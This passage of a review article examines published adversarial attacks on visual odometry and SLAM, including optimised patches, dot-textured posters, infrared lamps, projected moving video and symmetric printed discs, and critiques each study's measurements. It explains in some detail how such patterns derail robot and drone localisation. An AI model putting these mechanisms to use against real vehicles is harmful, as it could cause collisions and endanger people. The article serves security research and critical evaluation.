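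Compositing the patch could itself bias the odometry, whatever the pattern. If the detected markers jitter by a fraction of a pixel between frames, the inserted patch moves slightly against the real wall. This is unlikely to explain the attack's effect, because random patches inserted in the same way left the error slightly below the clean value.

The attack was weaker than in simulation. Without a patch, the error was about 15% of the distance flown. Patches made for single flights raised it to 34%, the universal patch raised it to 22% on its training flights, and universal patches raised it to 19% on unseen flights. On the unseen flights, the error after a second and a half was about 30 cm with a patch and 23 cm without one.

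Nemcovsky and colleagues attribute part of the difference to coverage, the share of the image covered, which they report as 8.8% on average. This agrees with the simulation, where coverages of 7.5% and 10.2% multiplied the clean error by 1.20 and 1.84. The recorded flights multiplied it by 1.28. However, the stated coverage does not match the stated equipment. Through a lens with the listed 82.6° horizontal field of view, a rectangle of that size fills about 2% of the image from 7.2 m and 3.5% at the end of the flight, while the listed range is 6.8% to 11.2%. The lens may have been narrower than stated or the rectangle larger. If the listed lens angle is wrong and TartanVO received it as the camera's calibration, the clean error was higher than it should have been.

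The recorded flights show that the attack works on real images of the surroundings, with camera noise and the drone's shaky motion. They do not show whether it would work if the patch were printed and then filmed. *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* (2026) lists lighting, distance and viewing angle among the reasons that digital attacks are hard to carry over to the physical world. Later work has nevertheless treated the flights as a physical test. For example, *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) credits Nemcovsky and colleagues with a severe effect in both simulation and real-world experiments.

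### Steering by the attacked estimate

In all the earlier tests, the drone's route was fixed in advance, but in the closed-loop test it could change with the position estimate. Nemcovsky and colleagues used a simple path follower that computes the next motion from the current position towards a target. They ran it once with the true position, to obtain a reference flight, and once with the position from TartanVO. In the second run, the simulated camera followed the computed motions, so an error in the estimate changed its next view. The ten flights, one from each starting point, went to random targets near the board, and each covered 45 m in 270 frames.

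The best universal patch produced an error of 71% of the distance flown, 1.12 times the clean error. The clean error was therefore about 63%, or 28.5 m after a 45 m flight, and the patch added 3 to 4 m. Nemcovsky and colleagues stress that patches optimised on 10 m routes still had an effect on longer ones without further tuning. But a drone whose estimated position is wrong by 28 m even without the patch cannot navigate by that estimate, so the test does not show an attack making a working system fail. With ten flights and so small a difference, chance could also account for some of the increase.

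The geometry of the test may explain why the clean error was so high. The flights ran from about 50 m to about 6 m from the board. If the camera kept facing the wall, the 30 m wide board filled the entire image over roughly the last 10 m. The board was black in the clean condition, so TartanVO then had almost nothing to match. An adversarial pattern has texture, which may have helped the flow network at close range even while the pattern misled it. The optimisation also used only views of the board from 40 to 50 m away. A fairer comparison would use an ordinary wall or advertisement as the baseline and stop the flights farther from the board.

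The clean error grew from 26% after 10 m to 63% after 45 m, which suggests a mixture of yaw error and error in the direction of travel. If a constant yaw error had caused all of the 26%, the error would have reached about 100% after 45 m, whereas a constant error in the direction of travel would have kept it at 26%. However, the long flights also differed from the short ones in other ways.

The study describes its measure as the gap between estimated and true motion. It does not report how far the drone ended from its target or whether it hit anything. In a closed loop, the estimation error can differ from the drone's final distance to the target, because a path follower using a wrong estimate will steer until the estimate reaches the target, wherever the drone really is. A patch could plausibly push a vehicle onto a collision course, but the experiment did not test this. The training loss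 was also untargeted, rewarding distance from the true path in any direction, so the attacker does not choose whether the drone drifts towards the building or away from it.

Nemcovsky and colleagues suggest that theirs may be the first adversarial attack on a closed-loop control system. Davidson and colleagues had already steered real drones with moving light in 2016, although without optimising a pattern against a neural network. The 2022 test did not measure the physical outcome of an attack, but Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) later did so in simulation in *Evaluating the End-to-End Impact of False Localization Attacks*. When a drone steered by ORB-SLAM3 flew towards a screen with moving patterns, its altitude deviated by about 70 m and it crashed.

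### What the attacker and the model had to know

Nemcovsky and colleagues gave TartanVO the true length of every step, because the network outputs only the direction of travel. They argue that a typical autonomous system can estimate its scale reasonably well from its velocity. The assumption removes the speed errors that a real system would make. It also limits the damage, because the gap can never exceed twice the distance flown when the step lengths are correct. An attack on a system that estimates its own scale could be stronger or weaker than the one they measured. The simulated drone also had no gyroscope data, although a drone that gets its speed from an inertial sensor normally has a gyroscope in the same unit, which measures rotation directly.

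The attacker knew TartanVO's weights and exactly where the board would hang. Every training and test view showed the board from nearly straight ahead, with starting points within about 10° of its axis. None of the routes tested a vehicle driving past a poster, which would move across the image and out of it. This could matter a good deal for TartanVO because its pose stage condenses the whole flow field into a grid of two by three cells and gives each cell its own weights, so a pattern that works near the centre of the image may fail at the edge. Nemcovsky and colleagues expect that choosing the location as well as the pattern would strengthen the attack. They cite work on feature-based SLAM in which a plain textured patch, placed at the right spot, caused false loop closures.

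They attacked only TartanVO and did not try the finished patches on any other system, so they did not measure the black-box threat. Even without an attack, TartanVO's drift was 26% in the simulated flights. Wang and colleagues reported average drift of 5.48% on KITTI, over stretches of 100 to 800 m. Percentages over such different lengths are only loosely comparable, but a fivefold difference suggests that slow flight towards a distant wall was already hard for the model. Doubling such a large error is little evidence of how the attack would affect a system with a small one.

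More accurate systems soon followed. *Deep Patch Visual Odometry* introduced DPVO in August 2022 and reported better accuracy than all earlier odometry on four benchmarks. DPVO's confidence weights and bundle adjustment might weaken the effect of a patch like this one. In its developers' tests, it worked best when it chose at random which image squares to track, so a richly textured poster gets no more of them than its area warrants. However, an attacker could optimise a patch against the confidence weights too, although nobody appears to have tried.

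### Later attacks

No later study seems to have tested a patch against an end-to-end odometry network or repeated the 2022 attack with a printed pattern. Researchers moved on to other targets. In *DAP*, Zhang and Mori used a patch with moving content against feature-based odometry in simulation.

Two lines of work come close to filling the gap. The infrared attack of 2026 targets optical-flow networks in the physical world. *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack* includes the physical test that the 2022 study lacked, with photographs of real patterned discs under objects, but it targets multi-view pose models. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) attacks a model of this kind with digital perturbations. It uses a trained generator to produce a separate perturbation for each frame in a single pass, on the grounds that one fixed pattern for all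 inputs ignores the geometry between views and transfers poorly. Nemcovsky and colleagues had accounted for that geometry by optimising their fixed pattern through the homography of every frame.

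## Patterns that mislead feature-based systems, 2021 to 2025

Hand-built odometry has no gradient for an attacker to follow, so attacks exploit its rules for finding corners, matching them and recognising places. These rules are public in the open-source code of ORB-SLAM2 and ORB-SLAM3. Between 2021 and 2025, researchers exploited them to cause wrong matches, false loop closures and tracking loss, and the latest attacks try to push the motion estimate in a chosen direction. Several of these attacks were tested on a real car or robot, unlike the patch attack on TartanVO.

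### How one corner finds its match

ORB-SLAM3 finds corners with a detector called FAST, which compares a pixel with a ring of 16 pixels around it. The pixel counts as a corner if at least nine neighbours in a row on the ring are all clearly brighter or all clearly darker than it. According to *Controllable Spoofing Attacks on Visual SLAM in Robotic Vehicles* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2025), ORB-SLAM3 looks for each map point's match near its predicted position, usually within 15 pixels. It then sorts all matches into twelve 30° bins by how far the corner seems to have rotated, and keeps only those in the three fullest bins.

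Checks on position and rotation do not help when neighbouring corners are identical. If a surface has identical dots ten pixels apart in the image, the search circle contains the right dot and its eight neighbours even when the prediction is exact. Their descriptors and orientations are nearly the same, so the match depends on image noise, and a random choice is wrong eight times out of nine.

A wrong match misplaces the point by 10 or 14 pixels. The optimiser should discard errors that large if it has enough correct matches from the rest of the scene. How much harm identical texture can do therefore depends on what else is in view.

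### Infrared lights in a car park

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *I Can See the Light*, attacked cameras with infrared light, which people cannot see. Many image sensors detect it and show it as magenta, and SLAM software may select the bright spots as key points. The researchers used off-the-shelf lamps and tested on a Tesla Model 3 and an autonomous driving platform. Besides causing SLAM errors, they aimed to create fake traffic lights and fake objects and to spoil the in-car experience. For the SLAM test they set up 74 infrared lights in a car park, according to Xu, Deng and colleagues, and the estimated path came out broken and uneven.

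Correct matches on a stationary lamp do no harm, so the harm presumably came from lamps that looked alike or that went on and off between frames. The attack also needs a camera that lets infrared light through, and many cameras have a filter that blocks it.

The later paper *Adversary is on the Road* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the attack as limited to ORB-SLAM2 in an indoor car park at night and dependent on customised hardware. The two papers share an author, Ting Zhu.

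### Dots hidden in advertisements

Chen and colleagues' attack, AoR, hides near-identical dots inside an ordinary-looking poster. In a first experiment, they put an undisguised pattern of repeated dots at the roadside and drove past with ORB-SLAM2 running. The software correctly matched the points outside the pattern but not those inside it, even with RANSAC filtering the matches.

A neural network then blends the dots into an advertisement, keeping the advertisement's layout but giving it the dots' texture. One training loss compares the output with the advertisement in a deep layer of an image-recognition network, where the features mostly capture shapes and layout. Another compares it with the dot pattern in the shallow layers, which capture fine texture. A second network then adjusts the patch to footage of the place where it will hang. Without that adjustment, the patches raised the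 error only slightly. The adjustment strengthened the attack by 60% on average in the three places where Chen and colleagues compared patches with and without it.

The attacker needs to know the site and own a similar vehicle and camera, but does not need the victim's images or the internals of its software. Chen and colleagues call this grey-box access.

The attack targeted five systems. ORB-SLAM2 and ORB-SLAM3 match corners, and DynaSLAM adds a step to ORB-SLAM2 that removes moving objects. pl-SVO and SVO Pro combine features with direct comparison of brightness. The tests used a BMW X3 on five sites of 20 to 80 m, a small wheeled robot on indoor routes of 5 to 20 m, and recordings from four driving datasets, where software pasted the patches into the frames. The table gives the root mean square position error in metres, first without the attack and then with it.

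| System | KITTI route 07 | Car, city centre | Robot, corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORB-SLAM2 | 3.31 → 20.39 | 8.69 → 18.93 | 2.15 → tracking lost |
| DynaSLAM | 3.25 → 23.20 | 8.34 → 20.17 | 1.98 → 5.77 |
| ORB-SLAM3 | 3.37 → 14.50 | 9.92 → 14.22 | 1.52 → 7.02 |
| pl-SVO | 17.62 → 23.21 | 15.39 → tracking lost | 5.50 → tracking lost |
| SVO Pro | 14.77 → 21.82 | 15.60 → 22.18 | 5.39 → 9.16 |

DynaSLAM's filter for moving objects did not protect it, which makes sense because a poster stands still.

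In the corridor, ORB-SLAM3 behaved as if the robot stayed in one place while it drove. If an estimate never left the start of a straight 20 m route, its root mean square error would be 11.5 m with the paths aligned only at the start, and 5.8 m with the best alignment of the whole paths. The measured error, 7.02 m, lies between the two. The largest single error was 19.27 m, about the full length of the corridor.

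### What 713% means

Chen and colleagues report an effect of up to 713%. This matches DynaSLAM's result on KITTI route 07, where the error under attack was 23.20 m, or 7.13 times the clean error of 3.25 m. The increase is therefore 614%. Unlike the percentages for the attack on TartanVO, the 713% figure does not depend on the distance travelled.

For the same added error, the ratio of attacked to clean error is higher when the clean error is small. On the Complex Urban dataset, the attack raised ORB-SLAM2's error from 10.73 to 34.94 m. That 24 m increase is larger than the 20 m it added to DynaSLAM's error on KITTI, but the ratio is only 3.3.

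The car tests have the opposite problem, because the clean errors were already very large. ORB-SLAM3 was off by 7.55 to 13.92 m on routes of at most 80 m, or at least 9% of the route's length. Chen and colleagues note that the attacked errors exceed the width of a road lane, about 3.7 m. The clean errors do too, so the car could not have steered by this estimate even without a poster. The robot and KITTI results are better evidence, since the systems based on ORB-SLAM2 and ORB-SLAM3 worked reasonably well there before the attack.

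Some errors measured under attack also differ greatly between tables. DynaSLAM's error in the city centre is 20.17 m in one table and 10.95 m in another, where the same group tests a defence. ORB-SLAM3's error in the library is 5.81 m in one and 10.31 m in the other. The runs may have taken place under different conditions, but Chen and colleagues do not report the spread across runs, so a difference of a few metres between systems is weak evidence that one resists the attack better.

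### Why bare surroundings help the attacker

The attack worked best where the scene had few other corners. On the car, it multiplied ORB-SLAM3's error by 1.82 in a rural area, 1.75 in a warehouse and 1.73 in a parking garage, but by only 1.42 on a campus and 1.43 in the city centre.

At a site with few visual features, a poster can more easily supply the majority of matches that the attack requires. Even when it supplies fewer than half, a filter that discards its points may leave too few for a stable pose. That would explain why so many of the attacked runs ended in tracking loss.

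Moving objects weakened the attack because they degraded the estimate even without the poster. With fewer than five moving objects around, the poster raised ORB-SLAM3's error from 3.26 to 16.06 m. With more than ten, the error was already 13.20 m, and the poster raised it only to 14.05 m.

The extent of the damage that the pasted patches did on KITTI is harder to explain. Each patch measured 80 by 80 pixels, about 1.4% of a KITTI image. ORB-SLAM systems also spread their corners evenly over the image, so a small patch cannot collect most of them however dense its texture. Xu, Deng and colleagues argue that such systems therefore discard many of the points crowded into a patch. The errors may have entered the map and done their harm there, but Chen and colleagues do not report what share of the matches came from the patches.

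The way the software inserted the patches may also have contributed. It used an affine transformation, which can stretch and skew an image but cannot reproduce perspective. A roadside patch seen at a slant would therefore change shape slightly differently from a real poster, and its points would seem to move relative to the scene. Nemcovsky and colleagues had controlled for such effects by testing random patches inserted the same way as their adversarial ones. Chen and colleagues tested random changes to scattered pixels, which ORB-SLAM2 rarely selected as features and which left its map unaffected. They do not report a run with an unaltered advertisement in the same place, which would have shown how much of the error comes from the dots.

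### A robot that turns towards the wall

Chen and colleagues also had the robot steer using the attacked position estimate. Its task was to drive 8.5 m along a corridor 2 m wide, relying only on ORB-SLAM3 for its position. In the clean run, it drove straight to its destination. With a patch 30 cm across on a rubbish bin beside the route, the estimated map showed the corridor curving, and the robot turned towards the wall. They infer a collision because the plotted path crosses the wall.

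This test went further than the closed-loop simulation against TartanVO because the system worked without the attack and the failure appeared in the robot's behaviour. The paper does not report how many times the test was repeated. The researchers did not choose the direction of the turn, and the dots offer no way to do so because each wrong match can point any way.

### Two places that look the same

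Attackers can also target loop closure, where errors do not have to build up frame by frame. If a vehicle's system confuses two places 300 m apart, the position error can jump to about 300 m at once, and the correction distorts the map between them.

Lajoie, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Perceptual Aliasing in SLAM via Discrete-Continuous Graphical Models*, define perceptual aliasing as different places producing a similar visual footprint. It happens without an attacker, in office corridors or rows of identical houses. They explain that it is hard to filter out because most outlier rejection relies on wrong measurements disagreeing with one another, while aliasing produces many that agree. If a system compares ten images of one corridor with ten of a similar-looking corridor, it gets many false links that all support the same mistaken conclusion.

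In 2022, Ikram and colleagues published an attack that uses a simple, richly textured patch to create false loop closures in ORB-SLAM. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (2025), the patch is highly effective, works whether inserted digitally or placed as a physical object, and needs no knowledge of the system's internals. Xu, Deng and colleagues add that it passes all of ORB-SLAM's geometric checks and was tested indoors.

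Before it accepts a loop, ORB-SLAM searches for one rotation, shift and scale that maps the current points onto the earlier ones. Two copies of the same pattern have the same corners in the same arrangement, so such a transformation exists and fits nearly all of them. The check fails because it can establish only that the patterns are alike. Showing that the places differ would require comparing the patterns' surroundings, and on a bare wall there may be little to compare.

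Xu and colleagues, in their 2022 review of sensor spoofing, tried a similar attack outdoors on ORB-SLAM2. They added patches and objects to two easily distinguishable places, a T-junction and a straight stretch of road. The software then found 34 pairs of matching points between them, enough to meet its requirements for a loop. When the vehicle reached the junction, its estimated position jumped to the straight road.

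*Why ORB-SLAM is missing commonly occurring loop closures?* found that ORB-SLAM frequently misses a large fraction of the real loops in KITTI and TUM RGB-D. The system can reject a true return to a place yet accept a false one, because a planted pattern may look more alike in two places than a real street does on two visits. Stricter thresholds would make it miss even more real loops and would do little against exact copies of a pattern.

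### One attack for each part of the system

Some of the same researchers later built SLAMTricker, a framework that Xu, Deng and colleagues describe in their 2025 paper. They consider the patches from their earlier review too conspicuous to be practical, and criticise earlier attacks for causing errors without controlling them. SLAMTricker first searches footage of the victim's route for moments when a single object could affect most of the points the system relies on, then works out what the object should do.

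The search rests on a density measure. For each map point in a frame, the program counts the neighbours within a set distance and marks the point if there are enough of them. The attack ratio is

$$R = \frac{n'_m}{n_m},$$

where $n_m$ is the number of map points in the frame and $n'_m$ the number of marked ones. If a frame has 56 map points and 20 of them sit in dense clusters, $R$ is 0.357. For the attack that shifts the estimated pose, the researchers set the threshold at 0.6. They do not derive the number, but it fits the majority condition.

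The framework has four attacks. The last column of the table gives the results of tests with a ground robot running ORB-SLAM3 on video from a GoPro camera.

| Attack | Part of the system | Mechanism | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose deviation | Tracking | Points that the system trusts move together | Estimate shifted sideways; the robot hit a wall |
| Relocalisation | Tracking | An object hides most of the points | About 12 seconds to recover a position |
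| Map point manipulation | Local mapping | Points disappear or appear between visits | The system missed a real loop |
| Illusion creating | Loop closing | The same object stands in two places | False loop and a wrong map |

Pose deviation works best when the vehicle is slow or stationary. ORB-SLAM corrects recent poses and map points whenever it stores a new keyframe, and it stores one only when the view has changed enough. At a red light the view hardly changes, so the correction may not come for a long time. Xu, Deng and colleagues cite typical red phases of 60 to 90 seconds, or 600 to 900 frames at KITTI's ten images a second. In a preliminary test, they shifted a share of the matched points slightly to the right over 50 frames, which produced a large pose error.

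In the robot experiment, a projector showed a still image on a wall until the system had added corners in the image to its map. The image then moved to the right. The robot's estimated position slid sideways, and as the robot tried to return to its planned route, it ran into the wall on its left. The still phase matters because the system treats points it has already matched many times as reliable. The attack uses the same deception as the moving laser grid of 2016, but against a system with a map.

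ORB-SLAM enters relocalisation mode when too few matches survive. In one recorded scene, a single object hid seven of 16 usable matches, and the remaining nine were too few. In the robot test, a second robot carrying white paper overtook the first and blocked its view. This attack adds no false points, and a delivery van parked in the wrong place could cause the same failure by accident.

Map point manipulation exploits the rules by which the software deletes map points. A new map point is kept only if it is found in enough of the frames where it should be visible, and if at least two keyframes observe it after three more keyframes have passed. In one scene, a white van that covered the densest cluster cut the number of map points from 56 to 21. Xu, Deng and colleagues took this scene and the relocalisation scene from KITTI route 01, a motorway on which ORB-SLAM2 and ORB-SLAM3 had very large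 errors even without an attack. The choice suits a framework that looks for weak spots, but it leaves open how much an attack would matter on a route where the system normally performs well.

### How often SLAMTricker succeeds

Xu, Deng and colleagues ran each attack 20 times on ORB-SLAM2, DynaSLAM and ORB-SLAM3, using scenes from KITTI, 4Seasons, EuRoC and TUM RGB-D. They report success rates in bar charts without printed values, so only the pattern is clear.

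- Pose deviation succeeded about equally often on all four datasets.
- Relocalisation depended on how the points lay in the scene. It was easy on EuRoC, whose dark hall has most of its map points on bright windows.
- Map point manipulation kept a high rate throughout.
- False loops were hard to create on EuRoC and TUM, because those recordings cover small spaces that offer few pairs of similar places.

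These rates measure how reliably an attack works at a place the search has already selected, not how likely an ordinary route is to contain such a place. With twenty runs, an observed rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 27% to 73%.

The robot experiments included video at 480p instead of 1080p, playback at two and three times the recorded speed, a person walking in front of the robot, and a different route. Lower resolution and faster playback both left the system with fewer map points, which made relocalisation and map point manipulation easier. Pose deviation hardly changed, because it depends on the share of points the attacker controls, not their number. For false loops, the paper reports fewer successes as the number of map points grows, which contradicts its own explanation that a false loop needs many matching points.

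The measurements also don't fully support the word "controllable". The attacker chooses which two places the system confuses and which direction the projected image slides, but Xu, Deng and colleagues report whether each attack succeeded, not how close the estimate came to a position chosen beforehand. They did not run AoR or the infrared attack under the same conditions, so their claim to outperform earlier attacks rests more on the range of goals than on a comparison of numbers. They acknowledge that SLAMTricker assumes a predictable route, and that they have not tested it in strong sunlight, rain or crowds, or against dense and neural SLAM.

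### Moving video in front of ORB-SLAM3

Two 2025 projects from Waseda University in Japan designed their attacks around moving patterns. In a poster on the Dynamic Adversarial Patch, Zhang and Mori place a patch at a vulnerable spot in a simulated scene and move its content in a fixed direction. They report serious deviation in feature-based odometry but give no numbers. Ebine and colleagues studied the same idea in more detail in the Phantom Path Attack, which projects a video onto a wall or screen in front of a drone.

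Ebine and colleagues avoid repetition in their pattern so that the software tracks every point correctly, unlike AoR, which repeats its dots so that the software mismatches them. If their pattern moves down and the software treats it as part of the building, it estimates that the camera is rising.

In a comparison of three black-and-white videos, one made from fractal noise produced about 11,400 FAST corners per frame, an artistic pattern produced about 1,600, and a checkerboard produced none. Where four squares of the checkerboard meet, the ring of pixels around the crossing point splits into four arcs of alternating colour. Each arc is about four pixels long, which is too short for FAST because it needs nine in a row. With the checkerboard, ORB-SLAM3 usually failed to start.

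Seven times as many corners did not increase the error. ORB-SLAM3 keeps only a preset number of features per image, so extra texture has no further effect beyond some point.

In the first set of tests, a stationary camera faced the screen for 30 seconds from distances between 0.8 and 1.3 m, first in the Unity simulator and then in a real room with a projector. The error is the distance between the estimated start and end positions. The table gives the results for the fractal video in the simulator and in the real room at noon.

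| Distance to screen | Coverage in simulation | False shift, simulation | False shift, real room | Real shift × distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m | 103% | 124.7 m | 231.1 m | 185 |
| 0.9 m | 81% | 114.9 m | 204.1 m | 184 |
| 1.0 m | 66% | 96.8 m | 199.8 m | 200 |
| 1.1 m | 54% | 81.0 m | 176.9 m | 195 |
| 1.2 m | 46% | 12.7 m, tracking lost | 162.2 m | 195 |
| 1.3 m | 39% | 18.3 m, tracking lost | 152.3 m | 198 |

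The largest shift was 252 m, with the artistic pattern at night. Ebine and colleagues conclude that the attack weakens once the screen fills less than about half of the view, because the software can then rely on the real surroundings. The simulated results support a change near that point but do not fully support that explanation. The small shifts at 46% and 39% come from runs in which ORB-SLAM3 lost tracking partway, so they are small because the estimate stopped, not because it was accurate. With the artistic pattern, ORB-SLAM3 kept tracking at 46%, and the shift was 92.6 m. It lost tracking at 39%, but also at 103%, where the screen filled the whole view. Coverage is at best a rough proxy for the share of points on the screen, and that share determines which motion the filter keeps.

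### Are those real metres?

The size of these shifts is meaningful only if ORB-SLAM3 had access to the scale of the scene. ORB-SLAM3 can run with a single camera, a stereo pair or a camera that also measures depth. The RealSense D435i used in the experiments supports all three modes, and Ebine and colleagues do not state which one they used.

The paper's own numbers suggest that the system used a single camera. With measured depth, a pattern sliding across the screen at a given speed should make the camera seem to move at that speed at any distance, so the shift would be the same in every row. Instead, the shift falls as the distance grows, and the last column of the table shows that the two are close to inversely proportional in the real room. A single-camera system would produce this result because ORB-SLAM, without measured depth, sets the typical depth of its first map to one unit. A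 screen at 0.8 m and a screen at 1.3 m then both count as one unit away, so the nearer one appears to move faster.

If this is right, the "metres" are arbitrary units, and the 252 m can't be compared with the width of a room or with errors in other studies. The direction of the false motion would still be meaningful, as would the finding that a stationary camera seemed to travel a long way.

In the drone simulation, however, the same software steered a drone along waypoints 1 m apart at a height of 3 m, and without the attack the estimated path matched the planned one. That requires an estimate in real metres, which a single camera cannot supply alone, so the simulation either used a mode other than single-camera or got the scale from another source.

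### A fall of 70 m from a height of 3 m

The best-known figure from the drone test, an altitude error of about 70 m, does not depend on ORB-SLAM3's scale because Ebine and colleagues took it from the simulator's record of the drone's true position. The drone started on the ground, 60 m from a screen, and flew towards it through a simulated warehouse at up to 5 m/s. As the video on the screen moved downwards, the estimated position drifted upwards, and the controller flew the drone down to compensate. A screen 12 m wide and 9 m high had the largest effect, and screens of 8 by 6 m and 4 by 3 m pushed the drone down less.

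A real drone could not have descended this far. The planned height was 3 m and the drone started at ground level, yet its recorded path ended about 70 m lower. It must have passed through the floor, which the simulated physics apparently did not prevent. A real drone would have crashed once the false climb exceeded its height above the ground, so only the first three metres matter. The paper's conclusion gives the deviation as about 60 m instead of 70 m.

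The test still shows the direction of the effect through the whole chain from camera to controller, which the fixed-camera tests could not. Its limits are mostly practical. From 60 m away, even the largest screen spans only about 11° of the view, so the false points can dominate only as the drone gets close. The simulated controller used a simple flight model to adjust height and sideways position. Ebine and colleagues have not tried the attack on a flying drone, and commercial drones may combine the camera with other sensors.

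## Attacks on models that estimate many camera poses at once, 2025 and 2026

Multi-view pose models need neither calibration nor a separate corner-matching step. Two published attacks target these models, one using a printed background and the other small changes to the pixels. Both come from research on 3D reconstruction, and neither was tested for how much drift it causes in a moving camera's estimated path. Their importance for odometry therefore depends on how odometry systems use the models.

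### From a set of images to poses

DUSt3R takes two images at a time and outputs a pointmap for each, which gives every pixel a position in three dimensions. Both pointmaps use the coordinates of the same camera, as *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2025) explains. Each pixel of the second image therefore has a point in the first camera's coordinates, and the second camera's relative pose is the one that projects those points onto their pixels. With more than two images, DUSt3R works on pairs, and an iterative step called global alignment merges the pointmaps and computes one pose per image. MASt3R builds on DUSt3R and adds local feature matching.

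VGGT (Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer) takes a whole set of images and, in a single pass, outputs every camera's pose and calibration, depth maps, pointmaps and the tracks of points through the images. Its developers trained it on a large mixture of 3D datasets, with the correct poses and depths as targets.

Memory limits how many images VGGT can process together, so odometry systems cannot run it on a long video all at once. According to Pang and colleagues, VGGT-SLAM and VGGT-Long cut the video into overlapping stretches, run the model on each and join the results where they overlap. VGGT-Long joins them with a rotation, a shift and a change of scale, while VGGT-SLAM uses a more flexible transformation that can also correct some distortions. Because each stretch is joined to the one before it, a rotation error in one join rotates the rest of the estimated path, just as an error in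 one frame does in ordinary odometry.

Pang and colleagues' HyVGGT-VO uses VGGT mainly as a fallback. A classical tracker follows points between frames. If it loses more than 20% of them, VGGT finds the matches instead, and RANSAC checks these because VGGT's output does not strictly obey two-view geometry. The system adopts VGGT's own poses only if too few matches pass. It computes these poses from ten keyframes and rescales them to fit the path so far. An attacker would have to make both the tracker and the matching fail before VGGT's poses replaced the estimate.

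VGGT's poses also enter a later smoothing step, where the system assumes they are noisier than the tracker's, by a factor of five for translation and two for rotation. A least-squares fit weights each measurement by the inverse square of its noise, so VGGT's translations get 1/25 the weight of the tracker's and its rotations get 1/4. Rotation errors also cause the fastest drift, so they are the more promising target for an attack.

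### A background that looks the same from every side

*Kaleidoscopic Background Attack*, by Ding, Yu and colleagues at the University of Science and Technology Beijing and Tsinghua University, targets scenes in which a few cameras surround an object on a table. The tabletop fills much of every image, so the models rely heavily on its texture. The attack covers the table with a disc made of 12 identical wedges.

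This disc looks the same after a 30° turn, so a camera that moves 72° around the table sees the same disc as one that moves 12°. Five evenly spaced cameras are 72° apart. A model that used only the disc, and output the smallest rotation that fitted, would place neighbouring cameras 12° apart. It would place cameras two positions apart at 6° in the wrong direction, instead of 144°. The wrong matches are consistent with one another, like those from the repeated patterns that cause false loop closures, so a geometric check on the disc alone cannot reject them.

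Ding and colleagues then optimised the texture of the segment to strengthen the effect. Ideally the optimiser would make the estimated orientations of any two cameras equal. But DUSt3R computes orientations only in the global alignment, and backpropagating through that iterative step is very hard, so they worked with the pointmaps. Over the disc, the values of each of the pointmap's three coordinates increase roughly in one direction across the image, and that direction depends on how the camera is turned relative to the disc.

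To measure the direction, the program cuts the disc in half along a line and subtracts the average value on one side from the average on the other. It repeats this along the perpendicular line, and the two differences give an arrow. Averaging over three such pairs of lines reduces the influence of the object, which hides part of the disc. If $\bar\tau_i^a$ and $\bar\tau_i^b$ are the arrows for coordinate $i$ in images $a$ and $b$, the optimiser maximises

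$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \frac{\bar\tau_i^a \cdot \bar\tau_i^b}{\lVert\bar\tau_i^a\rVert \, \lVert\bar\tau_i^b\rVert}.$$

The sum reaches its maximum of 3 when all the arrows agree, which happens when the model places both cameras on the same side of the table.

This loss ignores differences in the cameras' height and distance. *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack* explains in its supplement that when a camera rises or moves closer, the disc changes shape or size in the image, which a printed texture cannot easily hide.

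The optimisation ran for about 20,000 steps. Each step rendered one of 32 objects in one of six surroundings from two random viewpoints, with varied lighting, noise and sharpness. Every 500 steps, the program replaced colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

### The printed test

The researchers printed discs with radii of 15 and 20 cm and photographed 24 objects on them with five calibrated cameras placed 20 to 50 cm away. They took five sets of images per object. They had optimised the pattern using only DUSt3R. The table gives the share of camera pairs for which each model's error was below 15°, first for the relative rotation and then for the direction from one camera to the other. The middle column is for an unoptimised disc whose segments came from an ordinary tabletop texture.

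| Model | Rotation, ordinary tabletop | Rotation, unoptimised disc | Rotation, optimised disc | Direction, ordinary → optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUSt3R | 100% | 32% | 0% | 100% → 2% |
| MASt3R | 99% | 45% | 6% | 100% → 12% |
| Ray Diffusion | 79% | 29% | 6% | 96% → 17% |
| Ray Regression | 79% | 27% | 10% | 90% → 26% |
| PoseDiffusion | 64% | 19% | 14% | 61% → 23% |
| RelPose++ | 57% | 30% | 20% | 52% → 27% |

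DUSt3R failed completely, placing all five cameras at nearly the same position. The pattern also transferred well to the five models whose weights were not used to design it, which did not include VGGT. The last two models in the table kept more of their accuracy, but they were already wrong for more than a third of the pairs on an ordinary tabletop.

Optimisation matters less than it appears to in the table, because the unoptimised disc there had only one texture. Ding and colleagues compared ten textures on DUSt3R in rendered images, using a score from 0 to 1 that combines the accuracy of rotation and direction up to 30°. Ordinary discs with these textures scored 0.57 to 0.81. Dividing the discs into 12 identical segments lowered the scores to 0.10 to 0.45, with a grey ceramic tile texture scoring lowest. The optimised disc scored 0.08. An attacker who chose a good texture would need neither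 gradients nor access to any model.

They also ran COLMAP, the standard software for recovering camera poses from photographs, with learned matching. It found poses for 58.5% of the images of the ordinary tabletop and 97.3% of those with the optimised disc. Hardly any of the rotations were right in either case, because five widely spaced photographs are too few for this method. The disc gave COLMAP more matches, so it output more wrong poses. In an odometry system, the same effect could prevent the loss of tracking that would otherwise warn an operator.

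The attack depends on a large disc. Ding and colleagues report that small patches are largely ineffective against pose estimation because they have little influence on the rest of the image, and they made sure the disc filled a large part of every image. A landing pad seen from a drone or a worktop under a robot arm could meet that condition, but a poster beside a road could not.

The results also depend on widely spaced views. A camera that circles the table at 10° per second and films 30 images a second turns by a third of a degree per frame. The nearest false match on the disc is almost 30° away, so a tracker that searches close to the predicted position will find the correct match. The disc's symmetry becomes a problem when two views are more than 15° apart, for example when a system compares distant keyframes or tries to recover its position after losing tracking.

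The optimised texture might still harm a learned model between neighbouring frames, since it was optimised to make the model estimate no turn. For a camera that circles steadily, that estimate is an error of constant sign, the kind that causes the most drift. No one has measured this effect, and the optimisation included few pairs of views as close together as video frames, because it drew the second camera's angle around the table at random from the full circle.

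### Perturbations generated for VGGT

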